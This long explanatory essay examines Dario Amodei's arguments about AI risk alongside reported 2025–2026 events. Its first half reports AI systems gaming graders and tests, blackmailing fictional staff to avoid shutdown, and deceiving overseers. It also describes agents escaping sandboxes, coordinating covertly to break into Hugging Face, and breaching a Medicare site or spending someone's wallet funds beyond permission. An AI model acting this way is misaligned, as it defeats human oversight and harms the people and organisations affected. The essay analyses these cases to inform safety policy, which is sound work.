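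Training may also give an agent a different goal from the one its developers intended. If training rewards an agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, the agent may learn to write correct programs, or it may learn to get tests to pass. The difference doesn't show until the agent finds a way to tamper with the tests. This is one reason Amodei says training a model is more like growing something than building it.

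A simple model shows when training rewards cheating. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the agent can solve the task honestly with probability p. If it cheats, the grader notices with probability d and deducts f points, and otherwise awards the full point. Cheating earns more on average when:

(1 − d) − d·f > p

If the agent can't solve a task (p = 0) and the grader merely withholds the point for cheating (f = 0), cheating raises the agent's expected score even when the grader catches 99% of attempts. If the grader deducts a full point, cheating raises the expected score only when more than half of attempts go undetected. With an imperfect grader, the agent therefore learns to cheat mainly from the hardest tasks.

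### Impossible, inevitable or merely possible

Amodei points out that companies have already seen harmful behaviour in models they trained to be helpful, including flattery, obsessions, deception, blackmail and cheating. He is answering people who think a dangerous AI is impossible because developers train models to do what people ask. They argue that such a model has no more source of harmful impulses than a robot vacuum cleaner does. Amodei understands this to be the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models.

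Others think disaster is inevitable. They argue that an AI trained on many kinds of task will learn strategies that help with all of them, and that gaining power helps with almost any task. In their view, the AI will then treat the real world as another task and take control away from people.

Amodei replies that this is a vague argument about incentives which its supporters treat as a proof. It assumes that an AI pursues a single goal and works out every step from it. Anthropic's researchers have found models to be messier than that. A model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing can take on many personas, and later training seems mostly to select among these rather than give the model a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so it need not choose its methods purely by their results.

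Amodei thinks training produces strange behaviour for many reasons, and that some of it will be persistent and harmful. A model trained on many stories about rebellious machines might come to expect that it will rebel. Another might take a moral principle to an extreme and conclude that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. He thinks the combination of "intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability" is dangerous, whichever explanation turns out to be true.

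This view is more convincing than either extreme but harder to test. Amodei calls the probability of such a failure "measurable" but offers no measurement in the essay. He does predict that models will become more coherent over long tasks as they become more capable. If he is right, their misbehaviour should also become more sustained and better organised.

### Laboratory tests and the charge of entrapment

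When Amodei wrote the essay, his best evidence came from experiments. In one, Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting the company was evil, and Claude deceived its employees and undermined their instructions. In another, the researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Models from the other major developers often did the same.

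In a third experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then began to misbehave in unrelated ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating in these tasks was welcome because it would help them find flaws, which allowed it to cheat without taking on a bad character. This supports Amodei's idea of personas, since an AI that aimed only for a high score should have reacted the same way to both instructions.

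Sceptics say that such experiments entrap the model. If a researcher writes a scene in which blackmail is the obvious next step, a model trained to continue text will continue it, and this reveals little about what it would do in a real office. Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only in hindsight. He adds that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training tasks.

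The sceptics also point out that models can often tell when they are being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in some of Anthropic's checks before its release. A model that recognises a staged scene might just be acting out a role. But when Anthropic's researchers altered the internal workings of a test model to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. At least in that case, the tests had made the model look safer than it was.

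Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models in June and July 2025. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, no model was severely misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers intended, but the companies saw worrying behaviour in simulations with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests. In mid-2025, a sceptic could still reasonably say that all the alarming cases came from situations researchers had designed.

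### The break-in at Hugging Face

That reply became much weaker in July 2026. During internal tests of hacking skill, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were each supposed to work alone shared messages on a board they had improvised, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

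The agents were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other, as the formula for cheating would predict.

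Most of the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores. The majority of them already had the right answer, but they kept hacking for days because they had read public documents about the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board, but the managers who dealt with a related failure in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

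OpenAI also found that its training had probably made the problem worse. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the run rewarded some of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspected the same. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) quotes him explaining that a scoring program that doesn't see the cheating "pays out anyway", which makes the cheating more likely next time.

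### The Medicare portal and other cases

A smaller incident occurred a month earlier, outside any hacking test. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or kept its access.

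The direct harm was therefore slight, and the delay in disclosing the breach caused more anger. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't email the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the incident for another nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he considered the effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government now plans an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

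By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 such cases, most from May or June. Forlini describes one agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Another found someone's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to finish a task. Both agents' written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or permitted, but both went ahead. The second agent reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned".

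The nineteen published cases are very few compared with the billions of test and training runs that OpenAI reviewed, but they are not a full count, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Even a very low rate is worrying at this scale. If one run in a hundred million went seriously wrong, two billion runs would produce twenty serious incidents.

### What the incidents say about the three positions

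Sceptics can point out that the agents in both break-ins lacked the safeguards of public models, and that the July agents were taking a hacking test. They were trying to score well, not turning against anybody, and programs have pursued high scores for at least a decade. In one well-known experiment, an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

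This reading explains much of the July incident but not the Medicare breach, since research on medical spending isn't a hacking exercise. OpenAI's agents also cheated in other tests unrelated to security. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies the behaviour of AI agents, compared this to learning that a boy cheats in every class, not just computer class (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026)).

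The incidents refute the view that an AI can't do anything dangerous unless someone asks it to. They also give the pessimists some support. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and passwords that might be useful to the group, the kind of general-purpose strategy that the argument about power predicts. However, these agents got in each other's way, ignored each other's requests and never aimed at anything larger than a test score. Their behaviour best fits Amodei's middle position, because developers had accidentally rewarded cheating and increasingly capable agents pursued it with great persistence.

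The July incident is also relevant to the hope that many AI systems will keep each other in check, as people do. Amodei doubts this because companies train their models in similar ways, so the models may fail together. In his keynote, he had promised agents that coordinate at superhuman speed, and in July agents began to coordinate without anyone's permission. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Agents from a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, joined in parts of the attack.

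Using AI to supervise AI also has problems. In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect, but didn't consistently object to how the agent got them. Forlini reports that the most recent of the 19 incidents, from 6 October, involved a grader that tried to file fraudulent reports about its findings.

### Amodei's defences against autonomous behaviour

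Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which explains values and the reasons for them instead of listing rules. The company hopes that, if training selects among personas, a detailed description of a good character will guide Claude in situations that no rule covers. Amodei thought it realistic that by the end of 2026 Claude would almost never act against the spirit of this document. Although this is a demanding standard for one assistant, millions of copies could meet it and still act against the constitution many times in total.

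Amodei therefore wants several independent checks. He thinks researchers should learn to inspect a model's internal workings for faults, even when the model seems to work well. Companies should monitor models in use and publish any problems they find, and laws should require less careful companies to do the same.

OpenAI has since come closer to Amodei's view of the danger. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its training systems, The Jerusalem Post reported. In September it said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). Amodei also called for a slowdown that month.

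### Ability and motive

An AI that does exactly what a person tells it can still be misused. Amodei begins his argument about individuals by observing that a massacre requires both a motive and the ability to carry it out, and that few people have both. Someone able to make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. The people who most want to kill strangers usually lack the patience and discipline for the years of study it requires.

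There have been exceptions. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried and failed to produce biological weapons, although its chief biologist had trained in virology. Amodei's essay mistakenly calls him the cult's leader. Amodei fears that an AI could have supplied the missing expertise by guiding the cult step by step, as technical support guides a customer through a repair.

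Some invented numbers illustrate why this would matter. If one person in a million wanted to commit such an attack, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. If one in 10,000 of them had the skill, there would be roughly one capable attacker. If AI raised that share to one in a hundred, there would be 80 capable attackers without any change in people's motives.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could do this may still not want to. The work would take months, might infect the attacker and wouldn't resemble the violence such people fantasise about. If only one in a hundred of the 80 persisted, the number would fall back to about one. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change for no reason and organised terrorists are more patient than loners. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees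 a serious risk over several years and millions of users.

### Evidence on biology

Amodei's evidence comes largely from Anthropic's own tests. He wrote that by mid-2025 models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, and that they were nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a general scientific education through the whole process. He didn't give the starting probability. Tripling a 1% chance of success gives 3%, while tripling a 20% chance gives 60%, so the multiple alone doesn't show how large the danger is.

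Other studies have found smaller effects. In 2024 RAND compared attack plans from teams with a language model and teams with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, tested 153 novices on tasks in a laboratory. About 5% of those with AI completed the full set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pooled estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from slightly less likely to about 2.6 times as likely.

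The trial is the best reason to doubt that chatbots had already turned amateurs into virologists in 2025. It doesn't rule out the doubling that Amodei mentions, and it is weak evidence about December 2026, when the best models are far stronger. A finding of little added risk applies only to the models in the study, and new ones appear every few months. Amodei complains that sceptics keep overlooking this. In 2023 they said that models added nothing to Google, and later that models could explain theory but couldn't help in practice. Amodei's side also has reason for caution, because improvement in mathematics or programming doesn't prove that novices have become better at laboratory work.

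Anthropic has added a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers about biology. For some models, it makes up nearly 5% of the running cost. Amodei worries that competitors will drop such filters to save money, since nothing obliges them to filter. He also supports mandatory checks on orders by companies that make custom DNA. In one MIT study, 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled a test order they should have stopped.

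### Evidence on cyberattacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and Claude's output sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so the attackers still had to check it.

The Hugging Face incident showed how much the ability had advanced eight months later. OpenAI concluded that, without adequate safeguards, its models could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and that many other models, including ones anybody can download, would soon be able to do the same. Nobody had directed that attack, but a criminal could use a similar model to carry one out deliberately. If the model ran on the criminal's own machine, filters on a company's servers wouldn't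 stop it.

Amodei worries more about biological attacks than about hacking. Cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people on a large scale, and defenders can use the same AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. A disease spreads by itself, while vaccines and treatment have to reach huge numbers of people quickly.

### Governments

Amodei's fear about governments starts from a limit on today's dictators, who need soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders. People sometimes refuse. AI that did this work wouldn't, and he lists four ways a government could use it:

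- Swarms of armed drones could defeat an army or follow every citizen.
- Surveillance systems could read all communications and pick out the disloyal.
- Personal AI agents could shape their users' opinions over years.
- A "virtual Bismarck" could advise on strategy and diplomacy.

Suppose each of 1.4 billion people speaks about 16,000 words a day, or 21,000 tokens. The surveillance would require recording these conversations, which would be the harder part, and processing about 350 million tokens a second. In the ideal case, six clusters like the one in the earlier example could do the processing at a cost of roughly $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion a year at Amodei's prices.

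Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centers, and AI companies. He ranks China first because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing high-tech surveillance system. He thinks its own people are the most likely victims. He expects nuclear weapons to be an uncertain deterrent because a powerful AI might find ways to disable them, or a government might use propaganda to win control without giving its opponents a clear moment to respond.

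In New Delhi he was more diplomatic. He told Matthan that "we need to think about how democracies handle AI" and how they "confront other countries that are authoritarian", according to Digital Watch. He didn't name China. He also didn't develop the second item on his list, that democracies might use these tools against their own citizens, a warning that applies to India as much as to the United States.

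Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He regards mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home as entirely illegitimate. He is less absolute about fully autonomous weapons, which could help defend a country like Ukraine or Taiwan. His main fear is that such weapons would put too few "fingers on the button", so that a few people could command an army with nobody left to refuse an order.

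### The dispute with the Pentagon

Amodei had to apply this rule to his own government within days of the summit. The American military already used Claude on classified networks, and the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to permit every lawful use. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree to the department's terms.

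Amodei refused. President Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. Under the two rulings, Anthropic could work with other agencies but was excluded from Pentagon contracts while the cases continued.

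The government argued that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses what it buys. Amodei accepts part of this argument, since he thinks AI companies have too little accountability to hold great power. But he had already explained in his essay why he wasn't satisfied with "lawful" as the limit. He wrote that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record conversations in public places on a massive scale. Lawmakers have never had to forbid this, because until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings. Amodei would prefer new legislation to a company's terms of use, but no such legislation existed in February.

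The dispute also weakens the suspicion that Amodei talks about defending democracies only to sell to their armies. By refusing, Anthropic lost a large customer and risked punishment by the government whose lead in AI he wants to protect.

### Does his focus on China encourage a race?

Amodei's critics object that warning about rivals can help create the danger. If American leaders believe that the first country with powerful AI could dominate the world, they will be reluctant to slow down for safety. Chinese leaders who hear the same argument, and see the United States cutting off their supply of chips, have reason to hurry too. Both countries could end up with less reliable AI than either would have chosen alone.

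Amodei acknowledges the conflict between building AI carefully and staying ahead of authoritarian states. He argues that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody can enforce an agreement on them. He would instead deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He believes that China is several years behind in producing such chips in quantity, and that democracies could use this lead to develop AI more slowly and safely. He does see some hope of a worldwide agreement on biological weapons, because dictators don't want epidemics either.

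The plan depends on someone using the lead for extra testing. But Amodei also warns that AI that builds better AI could give the leader a runaway advantage. A government that believed this would want to reach that point as early as possible and wouldn't give up a year of its lead for testing. Competition between American companies also discourages delay, which is why Amodei wants common rules for all of them. Otherwise, export controls could slow China without making anyone in the United States more careful.

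## What Amodei asked of India, and what followed

In his keynote, Amodei presented India as both a market and a partner in managing AI's dangers. He asked its government to help test models for safety and security risks, and to study AI's economic effects with Anthropic. He offered more than he asked for, though much of what he offered was already under way.

### Requests and offers

Amodei wanted the safety tests to continue the work of the national AI security institutes, government bodies that examine models for dangerous abilities. India had set up its own AI Safety Institute in 2025, so Anthropic had an obvious partner. Amodei didn't say whether Indian testers would get access to models before release, when a bad result could still prevent it.

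He was more specific about jobs. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he offered to exchange information with the government and to hold meetings with economists, labour leaders and policymakers. An exchange makes sense because Claude's usage records show which tasks people give to AI, official labour surveys show who loses a job, and neither source covers both.

His other offers were projects with Indian organisations, which Anthropic had described three days earlier.

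| Partner | Project | State in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project | Tests of AI models on local tasks, such as farming and law, in Indian languages | In development, with plans to publish |
| Pratham | Exam practice for students, using Claude | 1,500 students in 20 schools, with 100 schools planned by the end of 2026 |
| Central Square Foundation | Advice and free use of Claude for groups that build teaching tools | Newly announced |
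| EkStep Foundation | Expert advice for farmers | Working towards a launch |
| Adalat AI (not in the keynote) | A WhatsApp helpline for people with court cases | Launched on 16 February |

Most of these projects were small. If Pratham's new schools are like the first 20, a hundred schools would serve 7,500 of India's roughly 250 million schoolchildren. The language tests could have a wider effect, because other developers could use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own models. But published questions may end up in training data and make later models look better than they are.

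### The New Delhi commitments

Amodei also said Anthropic would join the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) lists their launch at 10:15, immediately after his slot. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the commitments. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

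The two commitments are to improve understanding of how people use AI, by sharing anonymised and aggregated data, and to test models in more languages and cultural settings. Vaishnaw said the first would "support evidence-based policymaking on jobs, skills", Daily Excelsior reported. DT Next's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* gives the fuller wording of its aim, "advancing understanding of real-world AI usage". Daily Excelsior quotes Vaishnaw describing it as "advancing real-world AI usage", which sounds like a promise to sell more AI because it lacks the words "understanding of".

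Neither commitment is legally binding. Vaishnaw called them "a set of voluntary commitments", according to Asianet Newsable. The commitment on usage data is hard for outsiders to check because only the companies have the records. Anthropic could arguably meet it by continuing to publish its Economic Index, which predates the summit. The commitment on languages is easier to check if the companies publish their tests, since anyone can then run them.

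The commitments and the summit declaration differ greatly in subject from what earlier summits produced.

| Document | Who agreed to it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the European Union | Serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most advanced models |
| Seoul safety commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first | Testing for severe risks, and holding back models that remain too dangerous |
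| New Delhi declaration (2026) | 91 countries and international organisations, after three late additions | Access to AI, economic growth and social good |
| New Delhi commitments (2026) | Leading American and Indian developers | Data on AI use, and tests in more languages |

None of the four is binding, so New Delhi wasn't weaker than Bletchley in that respect. But a company could keep both New Delhi commitments while releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons. The language tests have some value for safety, because a filter tested only in English may miss a dangerous request in Marathi.

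### Benefits before risks

Governments had been shifting their focus away from AI risk for some time. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces the change from the Bletchley summit, which led to safety institutes and a scientific report on AI, to New Delhi's focus on "diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes". Amodei had complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that opportunity was now driving many political decisions, although the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023. He had criticised the Paris summit for this but didn't repeat the criticism on stage in New Delhi.

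India's organisers did address safety, since safe and trusted AI was one of the declaration's seven themes. Vaishnaw put the benefits first and then called for "collective solutions for mitigating risks", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. That order is defensible because India doesn't build the most advanced models and so has little direct control over how developers train them. It can, however, do a great deal about whether a farmer or a nurse gets any use from AI. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts similarly argue that wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown.

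The defence is weaker for risks that cross borders. An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics website, and Australia learned of the breach almost three months later. A country that depends on foreign models has good reason to want early access for its own testers. Amodei offered India a chance to work on this, but neither New Delhi commitment deals with it.

### Progress by December

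Anthropic's commercial business in India has grown quickly. In June 2026 it agreed to supply Claude to 50,000 employees of Tata Consultancy Services.

There was also some cooperation on security. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally* cites unnamed sources who said some Indian government agencies and private firms had recently gained access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. Anthropic had not released the model to the public because it was so good at exploiting software bugs. In April, India's finance minister had told banks to strengthen their defences amid worries about the model. Using a model to find weaknesses in one's own systems is valuable, but this is different from testing whether the model itself is safe.

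It is unclear whether Anthropic has published the Indian-language tests Amodei offered, given the government any data that it doesn't already publish for everyone, or reached an agreement with India's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic has signed a memorandum on safe AI adoption with Singapore's government, and a similar document with India would be the clearest sign that India had accepted his request. Pratham has until the end of December to reach its hundred schools.

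### The June export-control order

On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

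Users in India therefore lost access to both models, as Americans did, but could still use Anthropic's other models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July, after the government relaxed the controls.

Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could do the same. Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

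The short interruption showed Indian companies that Washington could cut off a model they relied on within hours of deciding to, without explanation. The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend* quoted the investor Aakrit Vaish as saying that it "completely changes things" for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country controls itself. Fortune (2026) reported that an American official had told delegates at the February summit that no country could build all its AI technology alone, but that "strategic autonomy" was achievable and "America wants to help". India had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supplies.

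India could protect itself by using models that anyone can download, since no government can switch off a copy already running in Bengaluru. But the best downloadable models are some months behind the leading ones. That may hardly matter for a farming helpline, but a software exporter competing for foreign contracts would notice.

### The photograph

The order was still in force when Amodei's visit to New Delhi caused a political quarrel. For the summit's best-known photograph, Modi took the hands of Altman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who were on either side of him. He then signalled to all 13 technology leaders to raise their hands in a chain, according to Fortune (2026). Altman and Amodei, who were next to each other, didn't join hands.

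In an interview published on 17 June, the journalist Emily Chang asked Amodei what had happened. He said that the summit was "extremely disorganised", that the organisers had changed the order of the line at the last minute, and that Modi was suddenly telling everyone to hold hands. He added that he wasn't criticising India in particular and that summits with heads of state are usually like this. The Wire's *'Narendra Modi Suddenly Telling Everyone to Hold Hands'* reports the exchange.

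Politicians from the opposition Congress party shared the clip, and one of them, Abhishek Singhvi, said the summit had been for "Artificial Image Management". Amit Malviya of the governing BJP replied that Congress had edited out Amodei's qualification (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls India’s AI Summit ‘disorganized’*). Malviya was right that the qualification mattered, but Amodei didn't use it to withdraw his complaint. Others at the summit had complained about traffic, poor Wi-Fi and confusing security checks.

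Chang then asked how anyone could trust the people building AI to cooperate on existential risk if they couldn't hold hands on a stage.

### The call to slow down

Three months later, Amodei asked his rivals for this kind of cooperation. In June, Anthropic had said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, Semafor reported. Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models.

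He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He had also seen from the break-in at Hugging Face what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

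His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Outside experts get the same kind of access as employees and check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and has since begun working with METR.
- **Coordination among democracies:** Leading AI companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
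- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well, but he didn't propose to stop training models. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study.

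How much companies would have to slow down depends on how close the critical level is. Suppose it were a time horizon of one working month, about 2.1 doublings beyond the November 2026 figure. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in seven or eight months. To delay that by a year, companies would have to slow to about nine months per doubling, slower than the trend from 2019. If the level were ten doublings away, they could delay it by a year by slowing only from 3.6 to 4.8 months per doubling.

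In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considered a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Whether it contradicts the keynote

The keynote's forecast supports the call to slow down, because more time for safety work is valuable if AI is only a few years from surpassing most people and its autonomous behaviour is dangerous. In New Delhi, though, Amodei treated the speed of AI development as a fact. He asked companies and governments to adapt to it and manage the disruption, and didn't suggest slowing down.

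The September plan conflicts more sharply with his January essay, in which he called even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He had allowed one exception, that democracies could give up some of their lead over China for the sake of safety, and the plan builds on it. His two reasons for changing his mind both date from after the summit, so the change looks more like a response to events than a sign that he was insincere in February.

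Delay would also do harm, by Amodei's own account of AI's benefits. He wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing it by a year would lead to six million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.07 percentage points. People who think the risk is negligible will reject a delay on those terms, but Amodei has good reason to accept one because he has put the chance of disaster as high as 25%.

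India might lose less than this suggests, at least at first, because companies use so little of what AI can already do. If progress slowed, Nilekani's farming projects could still spread. The slowdown would do more to delay the 20 or 25% growth that Amodei imagined, because that growth depends on much stronger AI.

### Replies from rivals and Beijing

Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, supported the call, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s warning* (2026). This partly answers Chang's question, but agreeing is easy until a company has to give up its lead. Each company would prefer that all of them slow down, but would gain most if only the others did. That is why Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies and rules that apply to everyone. Policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White's *AI leaders support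 call to slow pace of frontier development*.

The Chinese government was hostile. Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to block smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

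Xiang's objection is a serious one, because a country that is behind and can't buy chips has little to gain from promising to slow down, unless it expects something in return or fears the technology as much as its rival does. Amodei could answer that without the controls, American companies would have no lead, so they couldn't slow down to work on safety without falling behind.

Other people in China were more open to the idea. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) finds that the country's technology and policy communities are sceptical of a slowdown but don't reject it, much like their American counterparts. The two governments have also taken a small practical step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. It could help even if neither country agrees to slow down.
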